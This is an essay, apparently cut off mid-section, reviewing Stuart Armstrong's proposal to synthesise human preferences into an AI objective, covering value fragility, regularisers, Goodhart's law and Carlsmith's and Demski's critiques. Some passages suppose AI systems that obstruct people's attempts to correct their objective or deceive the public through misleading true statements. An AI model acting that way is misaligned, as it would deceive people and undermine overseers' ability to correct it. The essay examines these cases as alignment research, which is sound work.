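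A synthesis can pass the tests without following from a single principle or being the only acceptable answer. Armstrong wrote in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* that he found this freeing, because a designer can build a rough version first and improve it later.

### Why a doubtful preference stays in

In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, a post from January 2019, Armstrong gives two reasons for weakening an awkward preference instead of deleting it. The first is that a weak preference makes little difference to most decisions, so keeping it does little harm. The second is that most AI catastrophes people have imagined involve objectives that are too simple, and there is no clear line between good and bad simplicity. A designer may lose most of human value by simplifying too much, but only a little efficiency by simplifying too little.

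Suppose that wrongly dropping a preference destroys half of what the person values, and wrongly keeping one destroys 1%. The AI should then keep any preference that has more than about a 2% chance of being vital. Few preferences are so clearly trivial that anyone could be 98% sure they aren't vital.

The calculation assumes that keeping a preference loses little value, but small losses add up. Fifty useless preferences that each reduce value by 1% would together reduce it by about 40%, so their weights have to be very small. But when the AI adds preferences together, a preference with a very small weight may have no effect on what happens, as with the bacon eater's weakened wish for bacon. Weakening a preference therefore protects it only if the formula still lets weak preferences affect the outcome.

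A commenter on the post pointed out that adding a term can also do harm. The commenter imagined an objective made of a thousand weak preferences, one of which has a faulty definition and scores so high in a world full of paperclips that it outweighs the other 999. If each definition has one chance in a thousand of such a fault, an objective with ten terms has a 1% chance of containing one, and an objective with a thousand terms has a 63% chance. The commenter doubted that capping every score would be enough, because an AI might still put nearly all its resources into whichever term raised the total score most, and satisfy a wish to save the beetles by keeping a few in a box. Armstrong agreed, and said a soft minimum would handle this better than a sum. He still thought it was a bad idea to throw preferences away, since keeping them is necessary for a good outcome, even if it isn't sufficient.

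### How strongly to simplify

A *regulariser* is a standard machine learning tool for trading accuracy against simplicity. It penalises complicated fits, which stops a model from fitting every quirk in its data. Suppose a person has made a hundred moral judgements. The AI gives each candidate theory one penalty point for every judgement it contradicts and λ points for every term it contains, then chooses the theory with the lowest total.

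| Theory | Terms | Judgements contradicted | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus suffering | 1 | 30 | 30.1 | 31 | 40 |
| Five broad values | 5 | 10 | 10.5 | 15 | 60 |
| Forty particular values | 40 | 0 | 4 | 40 | 400 |

With these invented figures, the same hundred judgements lead to forty values, five values or one, depending on λ. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong recommends a very weak regulariser, which here means a small λ.

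The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked whether hand-made choices like this would eventually be superseded, as others in AI have been. He was referring to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues that methods relying on more computation have generally beaten methods that build in human insight. Armstrong replied that the lesson applies where researchers can measure success. For example, the designer of an image classifier can try several settings of λ and see which one labels new pictures best. But nobody has an ideal set of values to compare a synthesis with, so Armstrong said the data can't determine how strong the regulariser should be.

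This slightly overstates the case. A designer could hide ten of the hundred judgements and see which theory predicts them best. If the person's answers were full of noise, the theory with forty terms would predict badly, and that would be a reason to raise λ. This test can help to separate steady preferences from noise, but it treats every hidden judgement as correct, so it can't show which steady preferences are mistakes. If the person has a steady prejudice, the theory that predicts best will include it. The hidden judgements would also come mostly from familiar situations, whereas a powerful AI could create unfamiliar ones.

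### Idealising in small steps

Another way to resolve conflicts between preferences is to let people do it themselves. Someone reaches *reflective equilibrium* when they have revised their preferences and meta-preferences until the two agree. Armstrong distrusts this as a goal because people with very simple values reach it easily, and a person who is indifferent to everything is already in equilibrium. If an AI pushes someone towards equilibrium, its quickest route may be to delete whatever causes conflict.

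He also objects that equilibrium is a local condition. It only requires the finished morality to meet its own standards, so a person's values could change by any amount before they settled. He wants a result that is both consistent and close to the person's original values.

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) tells a story about how this could go wrong under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very advanced AI should do. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, such an AI would do roughly what people living now would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act on these wishes only as far as most people's wishes would agree.

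In the story, Armstrong wants to be more altruistic, so he becomes a version of himself that values other people more. That version makes itself perfectly altruistic towards humans and kinder to animals. The next one sees no good reason to rank humans above animals and cares equally about all sentient creatures. Its successor finds sentience too vague a boundary and includes all living things. Because viruses blur the line between living and non-living, the fifth Armstrong decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. The sixth finds beauty in everything. The seventh is horrified that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, and concludes that the most moral course is to end all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

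The seventh Armstrong still values people, but he values rocks as much, and there are far more rocks. No value was dropped from the objective along the way, so the story is an example of weighting fragility, and a complete list of preferences wouldn't have prevented it. Armstrong's remedy is to tie every later stage to the starting point. An improved self would have to satisfy what compassion meant to the first Armstrong as well as to the sixth.

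Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would show an AI the story as an example of what CEV should *not* do. He then imagined the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. Readers disagreed about which step was the first forbidden one. One thought the first step was already wrong, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anybody's values, while another objected only to the last.

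Other readers thought that Armstrong's remedy would block moral progress. One pictured a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. His horror at where the steps lead is no evidence against taking them. Another noted that if people can use their present values to reject future ones, a committed racist will never accept becoming someone who isn't racist, and suggested letting people move two or three steps from where they are. A third compared the story to children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and who set about solving "the problem of growing up".

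These replies weaken the story as an argument. It persuades because its ending is absurd, but people have found some good endings absurd too. The story still shows that a series of steps can end somewhere terrible even when each step looks like an improvement to the person taking it. Armstrong claims only that such drift is possible, so the story is enough to support his claim.

He also complains that idealisation tends to bring very different people to similar conclusions, and so must throw away most of the detail they started with. A commenter answered that there may be fewer satisfactory end points than starting points. That seems right, since pupils who begin with different wrong answers to a sum ought to converge. Convergence is worrying only when it comes from deleting whatever people disagree about.

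Reflective equilibrium may also be safer than the story suggests. One reader observed that it lets people revise their ideals as well as their desires, so they need to change less overall. When faced with the seventh Armstrong, the first could decide that he had wanted too much altruism. The story is mainly an argument against repeatedly idealising in one direction.

### The wish for a simple morality

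Some people want their values to be simple, and a synthesis that aims to respect meta-preferences can't ignore that wish. Armstrong imagines someone who wants a simple morality and, about as strongly, wants to protect values because they are fragile. Neither meta-preference automatically overrides the other, since each can only change the weights of other preferences.

*Synthesising divergent preferences* works through a case from population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off. An imaginary person has a vague preference for total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. They also care about equality, like simple models, and remember many examples of good and bad societies from history and fiction. The AI predicts that they would accept the *mere addition argument*, which assumes that adding people whose lives are worth living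 can't make a world worse. It also predicts that they would recoil from the *repugnant conclusion* this argument leads to, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one.

Someone who insisted on a simple theory would have to choose between the argument for total utilitarianism and their recoil from it. Armstrong's synthesis instead gives total utilitarianism some extra weight because the argument appeals to the person's love of simple models. It then adds three scores: total wellbeing, equality, and closeness to the remembered examples, most of which favour helping the worst off. The AI will accept a little more inequality for a large gain in total wellbeing, but it will avoid worlds that maximise one score and minimise the others.

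Armstrong excludes the wish that the *final result* be simple. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* mentions people who strongly prefer pure total utilitarianism to a mixture of 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else. Giving simple preferences extra weight still leaves the others some influence, but the wish for a simple result is satisfied only when all the others are removed, so a compromise doesn't satisfy it even partly.

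This rule can conflict with Armstrong's second test of adequacy, which requires a strong meta-value to strongly influence the result unless the person's other values oppose it. A devoted total utilitarian may have few such opposing values, so the rule puts avoiding disaster ahead of respecting that person's wishes. The scheme also uses the fragility premise twice, as a wish that a person may or may not have and as the designer's reason for limiting the opposite wish, so even someone who rejects the premise gets a synthesis built on it.

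### What the synthesis removes or weakens anyway

Armstrong replaces a preference that rests on a false belief with the preferences behind it. If someone wants to date a particular person because they mistakenly expect it to bring them happiness and respect, the AI keeps their wishes for happiness and respect but steers them away from the date. A preference that begins "trees can think, so" becomes one that begins "if trees could think, then". These corrections fit the fragility premise well, because the underlying value survives.

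Sometimes it is unclear what the underlying value is. Armstrong describes someone who believes that humans have souls and pigs don't, so that eating pigs is fine but defiling the human form with liposuction isn't. Without the belief in souls, this person might stop eating pork because pigs can suffer, accept every kind of human enhancement, or keep both opinions and start calling them natural and traditional. Armstrong would have the AI predict which of these would happen. He admits that the effects of some corrections would be hard to contain. If a religious fundamentalist's idea of heaven would in fact make everyone miserable, convincing them of this might break many other parts of their outlook. Removing an error could then also remove a value, and keeping that value as a conditional preference, of the form "if there were souls, then", would not protect it in practice.

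The synthesis can also reduce an urge's weight to zero if the person has a strong enough meta-preference against it. Most people fear fire and are glad they do, but someone may fear flying and wish they didn't. The fragility premise is a reason to stop short of zero. A person who finds boredom a nuisance might wish to be rid of it, and an AI that took the wish literally would delete boredom, one of the three values whose loss Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. People often want to lose only part of an urge. On a fairground ride, they don't want crippling fear, but they don't want to feel perfectly safe either.

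When a reader objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That requires telling the two apart, and in *Preference synthesis illustrated* (2020), which works through his own taste in Star Wars films, he doubts whether some of the meta-preferences he lists are genuine, since one looks more like an ordinary preference. Moral preferences are just as hard to tell apart from other preferences. *Moral as a preference label* proposes that they get extra weight only because people have a meta-preference for whatever they call moral, and notes that many people have "moral-ish" preferences about culture and entertainment.

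Preferences about extreme situations also get less weight because, Armstrong argues, people's concepts stop working there. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagines a subspecies of humans bred to be slaves, who want very strongly to be slaves but don't particularly enjoy it. Most people's objections to slavery assume that slaves are unwilling, and their respect for others' wishes assumes that those wishes roughly track enjoyment. Neither assumption holds here, so their intuitions conflict. The world of *Star Trek* isn't extreme in this sense because, despite its technology, the characters face choices that a present-day audience understands.

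Taken alone, this discount conflicts with the case for fragile values, which rests on how people judge extreme situations such as Yudkowsky's ruined futures. An AI that discounted those judgements would give less weight to people's warnings about such futures. Armstrong suggests a second rule that helps, which is to give ambiguous extreme situations a small penalty of their own, because large losses seem more likely than large gains far from normal life. The AI would then tend to avoid situations where it can't trust people's preferences. But Armstrong accepts that other considerations might overcome the penalty, so a strong preference that led towards an extreme future could still outweigh it.

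A synthesis of one person's preferences keeps any wishes to harm others. Armstrong says that if someone is evil, their utility function will be evil too, though he expects compromises to soften some of the conflict, such as an altruist with murderous tendencies combining charity work with aggressive online gaming. Armstrong would remove wishes to harm only when combining different people's preferences. His reasons come partly from game theory. For example, if a wish to hurt others counted, people could gain leverage by cultivating it.

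Adding people's preferences together causes problems even when nobody is malicious. *Combining individual preference utility functions* points out that many preferences concern how other people behave or what they experience, such as wanting others to share one's religion or have basic human rights. If Ann and Bob both want Bob to be happy, but only Ann wants Ann to be happy, a simple sum counts Bob's happiness twice. Armstrong would move Ann's wish for Bob's happiness into the shared part of the objective and give her personal wishes some extra weight in return.

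Armstrong finds it harder to say which wishes are malicious. Wanting somebody dropped slowly into boiling acid clearly is malicious. Enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess is, strictly, also a pleasure in someone else's loss, and a person without any such feeling might be a very different person. He suggests toning such wishes down and allowing the mild ones. The fragility premise supports that caution, but the reason to exclude any malicious wish is that other people's values are also at stake. The premise can't justify the exclusion on its own, because for the sadist, losing the wish is an omission like any other.

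### The case for dropping more

Many philosophers would defend a simple theory by arguing that intuitions are unreliable. People's judgements change with their mood and the wording of a question, and a theory gives them a reason to overrule some of them. A synthesis that preserves every judgement will also preserve the mistaken ones.

One of Armstrong's readers raised a related worry about *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If total hedonic utilitarianism is the true theory, a synthesis that devotes only a small fraction of the universe's resources to it is a terrible outcome. Armstrong doubts that there is a true theory, and asks those who disagree to define their terms and start proving their claims. If a person strongly wanted to follow the true theory, and one turned out to exist, Armstrong would let it play a large part in that person's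 synthesis but not dominate it. The reader's point still limits the asymmetry of risk, because keeping extra preferences does little harm only from the viewpoint of someone who values many things. A convinced hedonist would object that every extra preference takes resources from the only thing that matters.

A more specific reason to distrust intuitions is their origin. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. An *evolutionary debunking argument* is the same reasoning applied to values: natural selection shaped them but doesn't track moral truth, so people aren't justified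 in holding them.

Some of these arguments apply only to particular values, such as the urge to punish or the habit of ranking humans above other animals, while others apply to all values. Arguments against all values would undermine even the ones Armstrong most wants to protect, since boredom and sympathy also have evolutionary origins, and would leave nothing to replace them. Dale and Saad note that aligning an AI with "whatever the true moral theory is" doesn't avoid this problem, because choosing that aim is itself a value judgement.

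The arguments have less force if, as Armstrong thinks, there is no independent moral truth that values could fail to match. There is a fact about where baobabs grow, but on his view there is no comparable fact about whether friendship matters. Dale and Saad reply that values could still be vulnerable to the arguments. If what is right for a person depends on what they would believe after fully informed reflection, then learning where a belief came from might make them give it up. Armstrong's scheme can allow for that only if the person has a meta-preference against values with disreputable origins.

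Dale and Saad also find an asymmetry, with similar implications to Armstrong's. Responding correctly to a debunking argument wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe, but responding wrongly could make almost any powerful AI dangerous. They therefore want AIs to err towards changing their values too little. For example, an AI might correctly learn to reject prejudice against other species because it stems from tribal feeling, then also reject the special importance of friends and family because that could have the same source. As in the Mahatma Armstrong story, a reasonable correction would have generalised too far.

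They are less comfortable than Armstrong with aligning AI to human preferences. They write that some people are sociopaths and sadists, and that humanity's moral record suggests such alignment could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. A weak regulariser makes this problem worse, because it keeps prejudices along with everything else. Armstrong can reply that many prejudices rest on factual errors, which the synthesis corrects, and that combining different people's preferences removes wishes to harm. But neither step would remove contempt that rests on no factual claim and involves no wish to harm anyone, such as a settled feeling that certain people don't matter.

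### Locking in today's values

A synthesis that preserves a person's present values also preserves whatever is wrong with them. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* illustrates this with a group of Ancient Greeks who have to instruct a very powerful AI. They know that people change their minds and that they may be wrong about some things themselves. But they can't just tell the AI to do what is right, because it can't compute "right". Similarly, a designer today who gave the AI an off-the-cuff definition of "liberal democratic values" would have to live with that definition for a million years.

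Part of Armstrong's answer is that people's present values already include views about how those values should change. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives examples such as wanting to adopt a philosophical position if someone offers a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disaster. A synthesis made today can include such conditions. Learning facts can also change what people pursue without changing their basic values, as when someone who wants everyone to flourish starts to support anarchism after discovering that it would achieve this.

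Armstrong's rule that the AI may ask only short questions limits how far this can go. The rule would fail for someone who wishes to believe any long theory that sounds convincing, though Armstrong suggests that such a wish might cancel itself out, because many different theories can sound convincing. But much moral progress has depended on long arguments, and the rule that protects the novelist from a clever AI would also have kept the Greeks from hearing a good case against slavery.

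In the interview, Armstrong concedes that he hasn't captured everything people mean by moral learning, or even everything he means by it, and calls this "a large hole". He can't simply defer to his future self, because he has many possible future selves and might become a Nazi under enough pressure, or a saint. He would be willing to average his present values with those of his "reasonable" future selves, if anyone could define "reasonable".

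A reader suggested treating the scheme as a second-best option, for use only if competition or lack of time forces a choice, and otherwise keeping the future open. The asymmetry of risk supports this, because a synthesis made today would leave out the values a person would reach after years of honest reflection, and nobody knows which of those would turn out to be vital. Waiting is also risky, because present values can be lost while people reflect. Dale and Saad propose that human overseers should be able to correct an AI's mistakes about values after it is in use. That would leave room for learning, but the AI would have to accept corrections to the objective it was built to pursue.

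## Whether an approximate synthesis is safe if values are fragile

Nobody could carry out Armstrong's procedure exactly, because the ideal synthesis depends on millions of judgements that the person has never made. Armstrong concedes in his research agenda that, by many formal measures, a real AI could approximate this ideal "only very badly".

Armstrong recommends a complete synthesis because optimising a slightly wrong objective can be ruinous, but an approximate synthesis is itself a slightly wrong objective, so the same argument counts against it. If every small error were ruinous, a designer who kept ten thousand preferences would do no better than one who kept five. An approximate synthesis is therefore safe only if its remaining errors are not the ruinous kind.

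### Would a capable AI notice the failure?

One of Armstrong's answers relies on the AI's intelligence. He imagines an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain. He argues that anyone can see that most people's preferences don't endorse total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI will see this at least as clearly and avoid that outcome. He finds it hard to think of a failure that people would plainly recognise and a smart AI would miss. The approximate objective might then differ a great deal from the ideal one and still lead to a world that ranks highly under the ideal one. He adds that arguments of this type need care.

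A reader of the agenda objected that the AI's intelligence is no evidence that the synthesis worked, because, as the reader understood the plan, one algorithm works out the person's utility function and a separate AI then maximises it. Armstrong replied that he had meant an AI that approximates the ideal synthesis. The reader accepted that, if the ideal is a good definition of what people want, such an AI shouldn't end up with an objective whose problems people could identify. This left the problem of how to tell an AI to aim at the output of an ideal procedure that nobody can run. Armstrong proposed giving the AI a way of connecting concepts to the world, a definition of the ideal, and some valid ways of approximating it. He said this needed more research, as did the question of whether the ideal captures what people care about.

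The answer therefore depends on how designers use the synthesis. They could run a rough version and give an AI the result as its goal. If loneliness scores well by mistake, the AI may bring it about even while understanding that people would hate it, just as the AI that wants titanium cubes can understand happiness without wanting it. Alternatively, the AI's goal could be whatever the ideal synthesis would produce, with the rough version serving only as evidence about that. A clash between the rough version and an obvious human preference would then be a reason to distrust the rough version. Armstrong's argument works for an AI that treats the rough version as evidence, but giving an AI such a goal is a large part of the alignment problem.

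The argument also covers only failures that people could recognise. Armstrong expects them to recognise any failure, partly because the synthesis is cautious about extreme situations. He has argued elsewhere that there can't be an "indescribable hellworld", a terrible world whose badness nobody could describe. Even if he is right, people might need someone to point the badness out, and an AI with a faulty objective would have no reason to do so.

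Including all of a person's preferences in the synthesis gives a more modest protection that doesn't depend on the AI's goodwill. Armstrong worries that bad extrapolation from someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth could lead an AI to conclude that it should kill everyone. But the person also has a strong preference against killing everyone, and including it will tend to prevent that conclusion. More generally, a complete synthesis contains the preferences that would make the person call an outcome a disaster, which a short objective may omit.

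### Small errors of weight

Armstrong's other answer, in the Future of Life Institute interview, is that small changes in the weights given to different preferences may change the outcome a lot without making it much better or worse. His example is someone torn between total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism, which divides total wellbeing by the number of people. A powerful AI that mixed the two theories 50/50 would create a very different future from one that mixed them 45/55 or 55/45, and judged by any one mixture, the futures produced by the other two would be very bad. But the person never meant exactly 50/50, so from their point of view all three mixtures are about equally good. Armstrong adds that none of them would really be acceptable, since they leave out so much else, but he expects the point to hold once every preference is included.

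He treats this as a requirement on the method. If a slight change to the synthesis would lead to disaster, he says, something has gone wrong with the whole approach.

A small calculation shows when the requirement holds. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between friendship and fun.

| How the person combines them | What the AI maximises | Friendship, fun | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
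| 0.55 × friendship + 0.45 × fun | 0.45 × friendship + 0.55 × fun | 0, 100 | 18% |
| √(friendship × fun) | friendship^0.45 × fun^0.55 | 45, 55 | 0.5% |
| √(friendship × fun) | 0.45 × friendship + 0.55 × fun | 0, 100 | 100% |

When the person and the AI both add, the AI picks the opposite extreme from the one the person wanted, yet the person loses less than a fifth of the value. This fits Armstrong's description well. When both multiply, the error in the weights hardly matters. But if the person multiplies and the AI adds, the person loses everything, even though the AI's objective includes both goods and weights them nearly equally. Armstrong's answer is about errors in the weights, but a rough synthesis could also get the formula wrong.

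He also does not think a synthesis with wildly wrong weights would be safe. In the same interview, he calls giving some preferences far too much priority over others the most obvious route to disaster.

### Does uncertainty defeat Goodhart's law?

An AI could also allow for its own mistakes. Armstrong expects that if it knows people would hate to lose something important, but isn't sure what, it will act cautiously and preserve anything that might be valuable until it finds out. He had worked on this idea earlier the same year.

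Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, imagines a robot that loses one point for each turn it takes to reach a flag and 100 points if it runs over a baby. It steers round the baby but crushes some vases, because nobody specified a penalty for crushing them. He would prefer the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things people don't want crushed. It might estimate from a few labelled objects that people value about one type of object in six, at a tenth of the value of a baby. Crushing two unknown objects then has an expected loss of 2 × 10/6, or about 3.3 points, which the robot weighs against the extra turns needed to avoid them.

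People tend to underestimate how much they will mind, and the robot can allow for that too. Suppose they first say they value one object in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, when they actually value one in three. A robot that spots the trend can move to one in three before they do, and will then risk crushing only one object. It is harder to allow for a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of. As Armstrong points out, the idea that human value is fragile is quite recent, and before then nobody could have told an AI to take it into account.

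In December, Armstrong (2019) asked in *When Goodharting is optimal* why people fear Goodhart's law. A robot stands between two squares. It assigns a 50.1% probability to people wanting it on the left square and 49.9% to their wanting it on the right, so it goes left and stays there for ever. Moving back and forth would waste turns between the squares, so even someone who wanted the robot on the right would have approved of its policy of picking one square and staying there, provided they didn't yet know which square it thought more likely. The robot's behaviour still looks like a bad case of Goodhart's law, because a tiny difference in probability has decided everything.

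Armstrong concludes that people fear such outcomes because they know things about their own values that the example leaves out. One is that values have diminishing returns. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, the robot's best plan is to keep going back to both squares, even if it thinks one is much less likely to be right. He expects real values to behave like this, since a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both.

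It also matters whether the possible goals conflict. If a new square scores 0.7 if people wanted left and 0.5 if they wanted right, its expected score is 0.60, which beats 0.501. The robot goes there, and the result has some value whichever direction people wanted. But if the new square scores 1.5 for left and −0.1 for right, its expected score is 0.70, and the robot goes there even though this is bad for anyone who wanted right. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented that the robot in these examples can't learn any more about what people want. He said that when a robot can learn more, acting on its current estimate is almost always a mistake, and Armstrong agreed.

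In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski had already doubted that uncertainty solves the problem. A Bayesian AI represents its uncertainty as probabilities, so it would optimise an average of the candidate objectives, weighted by how probable each is. Demski asks why this would be safe if optimising one roughly correct objective is dangerous, since the average is just another roughly correct objective. Averaging gives the AI some incentive to hedge, but the AI will still do something terrible by one objective's standards if it scores well enough on enough of the others.

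Suppose that each candidate set of values scores outcomes from 0 to 1, that the true values have probability w, and that the AI adds up the scores weighted by probability. An outcome that is perfect by the true values and worthless by all the others has a weighted total of w. An outcome that is worthless by the true values and perfect by all the others has a total of 1 − w, so the AI prefers it whenever w is below one half. This is why Demski says the true values need a probability above one half to be sure of any consideration. When w is above one half and an outcome with a total of w is available, the AI will choose an outcome with at least that total. At most 1 − w of the total can come from the other candidates, so the chosen outcome must score at least (2w − 1)/w by the true values, which is a third if w is 0.6 and 89% if w is 0.9.

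If the AI is choosing between detailed accounts of everything a person cares about, no single candidate is likely to have a probability anywhere near that high. Demski accepts that the worst case is too pessimistic, because candidates become probable by fitting what people say and do, so most should largely agree with the true values. But they will agree best about familiar situations. In the discussion below the post, Demski argues that a powerful optimiser would search unfamiliar situations, which offer more room for extreme scores, and that the other candidates could outweigh the true values there.

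A commenter suggested that the AI should ask people about any plan that rates very badly under a plausible candidate for their values. Demski replied that an AI wouldn't use unlimited resources to get an answer. For example, it wouldn't spend a whole galaxy's resources on learning ever finer details of human preferences. Some candidates may also be impossible to tell apart with the available evidence.

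In his reply to the post, Armstrong uses fragility as a defence. He says the one-half threshold assumes that true value is roughly proportional to resources. If the true values fall steeply when some key component disappears, and the AI knows this, even a low-probability candidate is enough to deter it from removing that component. For example, a candidate with a probability of 10% that assigns −100 to an outcome takes 10 points off the total, and the other candidates can't make up for that if none scores the outcome above 1. He suggested combining all the candidate features with a soft minimum. Demski mentioned a similar alternative, multiplying the candidates' scores with their probabilities as exponents, so that the AI would never reduce one score to zero for the sake of the rest.

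Either method also gives considerable power to mistaken candidates. If one of them assigns no value to a world without sundials, the AI will have to keep making sundials. Wei Dai, a commenter on Armstrong's April post, objected that an AI with a permanently vague objective could waste astronomical resources on things that people might have valued but don't. It might also obstruct people's efforts to work out what they do value, because they would then want to change its objective. Armstrong accepted that some vagueness would always remain, but thought the drawbacks acceptable if the alternative was probably to maximise the wrong thing.

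The size of the loss depends on the person. Suppose the AI multiplies the scores, and each candidate set of values requires resources for something different. Each candidate then gets a share equal to its probability, so true values with a probability of 1% get 1% of the resources, or 200 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Someone who would be almost satisfied with a single thriving galaxy loses practically nothing, while someone for whom value grows in proportion to resources loses 99% of the possible value.

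Uncertainty thus helps only if three conditions hold. First, the AI must assign a reasonable probability to the true values, or to something close to them. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest condition to guarantee, because a learning method that favours simple hypotheses will give the true values a lower probability for being complicated. Second, the AI must account for diminishing returns. Third, there must be a limit to how much one candidate's score can rise from harming another's. Otherwise, a candidate with extremely high scores in strange situations will dominate, however unlikely it is. Armstrong would prevent this by putting all the candidates on a common scale.

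Demski also objects to assuming that the true values are among the candidates, since people may not have an exact utility function. Armstrong answers that he defines the ideal as the output of a procedure, so a large enough set of candidates must include it. This answers the objection in theory, but a real AI would still have to find the ideal among the candidates. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, explains why this is hard. Ideal beliefs about values would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge allowed. But the actions that look best are usually far from the cases designers have data on, so the agent has to rely heavily on its starting assumptions there, and good ones are notoriously difficult to specify.

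### Other people's values as a rough copy

The question of how wrong an objective can be before it ruins the outcome applies to any two sets of values, including those of two people. *An even deeper atheism*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explores this question and begins by reconstructing the general argument for fragility. Two slightly different objectives may agree closely about familiar situations but диverge in the much larger space that extreme optimisation searches. A top score on the wrong objective is then no evidence of a good score on the right one, so the best guess is that the outcome is as valuable as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

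Carlsmith points out that this isn't conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) provides part of the explanation. It proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how often the measure is very far from the goal. Suppose that a state's score is its true value plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves of the same width, on average half of any increase in score is an increase in true value, so optimising harder keeps helping. But if huge errors are much more common than huge true values, a state with an enormous score almost certainly has an enormous error, and its true value is probably ordinary. A few preferences whose scores can become extremely large are therefore more dangerous to an approximate synthesis than many moderate mistakes.

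The general argument also applies to people. Carlsmith has friends whose values would allow two of Yudkowsky's ruined futures, the endlessly repeated experience and the pleasures without contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends seem as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser. Classical utilitarians, who count both pleasure and suffering, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people can't trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after a book has slightly changed their values.

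Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips. A friend's values are a rough copy of one's own, with most of the same components in different proportions, so someone who would be glad to live in a future a friend had designed has some reason to think their values can survive errors of that size. This is only weak evidence, because a friend also cares what other people want. In a later essay on value fragility, Carlsmith suggests that even a little concern for someone else's values can make the fragility claim false. A botched synthesis might not include any such concern.

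The later essay defines value fragility generally as the claim that if two value systems differ even slightly, a future optimised intensely for one will have little value according to the other. Carlsmith treats this as independent of the claim that people who start with slightly different values would still disagree after reflecting on them. He guesses that small variations on one person would often reach the same values after reflection. An approximate synthesis is a small variation on one person, so an AI that used it as a starting point for reflection might correct many of the synthesis's errors. This helps Armstrong's scheme less, because he wants to fix the utility function early and distrusts long chains of reflection.

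Carlsmith also asks whether the optimisation has to be extreme. It doesn't if the values are as different as a person's and a paperclip maximiser's, because even a half-hearted attempt to make paperclips produces very little that people want. A closer comparison for slightly wrong values is Carlsmith's example of an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly wrong ideas of what these words mean. If it thought honesty forbids false statements but permits misleading true ones, it might do years of office work without anyone noticing a difference. But it could use true statements to keep everybody deceived if it ran the world's news services. Carlsmith thinks that values this similar lead to very different outcomes only under fairly extreme optimisation, and regards the amount required as an open question.

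### Which errors values have to survive

The case for completeness depends on values being very fragile to omissions but only slightly fragile to errors in weighting. If people could lose any one component of value without much harm, a shorter objective would be enough. If slightly wrong weights were disastrous too, an approximate complete synthesis would fail along with the simple objectives, and designers would do better to limit how hard the AI optimises.

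An approximate synthesis could be safe even if values are fragile, if the first bit of something like friendship matters enormously and each further bit matters less. Having no friendship would then be disastrous, but having somewhat too little would be only a pity. The geometric mean behaves this way, which is why halving one weight out of ten reduced the value by only 2%, while omitting that component reduced it to zero.

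Much larger errors of weight can also be tolerable. Take ten equally important components again, and suppose the AI doubles the weights of five and halves the weights of the rest. After rescaling, each of the favoured five gets 16 of the 100 units and each of the others gets 4, so the geometric mean falls from 10 to 8. If the weights are off by a factor of ten instead of two, the amounts are 19.8 and 0.2, and the mean falls to about 2. On this view of value, the weights only have to be roughly right. The rule for combining them still has to be right, because, as Cross and colleagues proved, an objective that responds to every attribute can lead to the worst point on the Pareto frontier.

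An approximate synthesis will also miss some preferences altogether, but this matters less if it starts with a great many. A love of novelty probably appears in hundreds of small judgements about food, films, walks and conversation. Suppose there are a thousand of them, and the AI has only a 1% chance of capturing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that it captures none is about 1 in 23,000. It will typically capture around ten, and if it misses other preferences at the same rate, novelty will keep roughly its proper share of the weight. Sampling widely thus turns most omissions into errors of weight, which values of this shape can survive. If a designer instead writes down five broad values by hand, forgetting one removes it completely.

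But the misses may not be independent. If the AI can't tell which physical systems are conscious, it will misread every preference about consciousness, however many it has collected. It could also miss every preference related to a value that people take for granted, because short questions about ordinary life would rarely bring that value to mind.

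## When a simplified value model is enough

Armstrong wants a complete synthesis for situations in which AI determines most of humanity's future. Many designers have more modest plans, such as an AI that does one job without changing much else, one that only answers questions, or a *corrigible* one, which lets people correct it and switch it off. In a 2019 post, Armstrong accepted that a simplified value model can be enough for AIs like these, but argued that they all need one.

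### A nuclear war or a yellow light

Armstrong imagines scientists who announce a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. One turns on a green light, one a red light and one a blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the scientists can't remember which.

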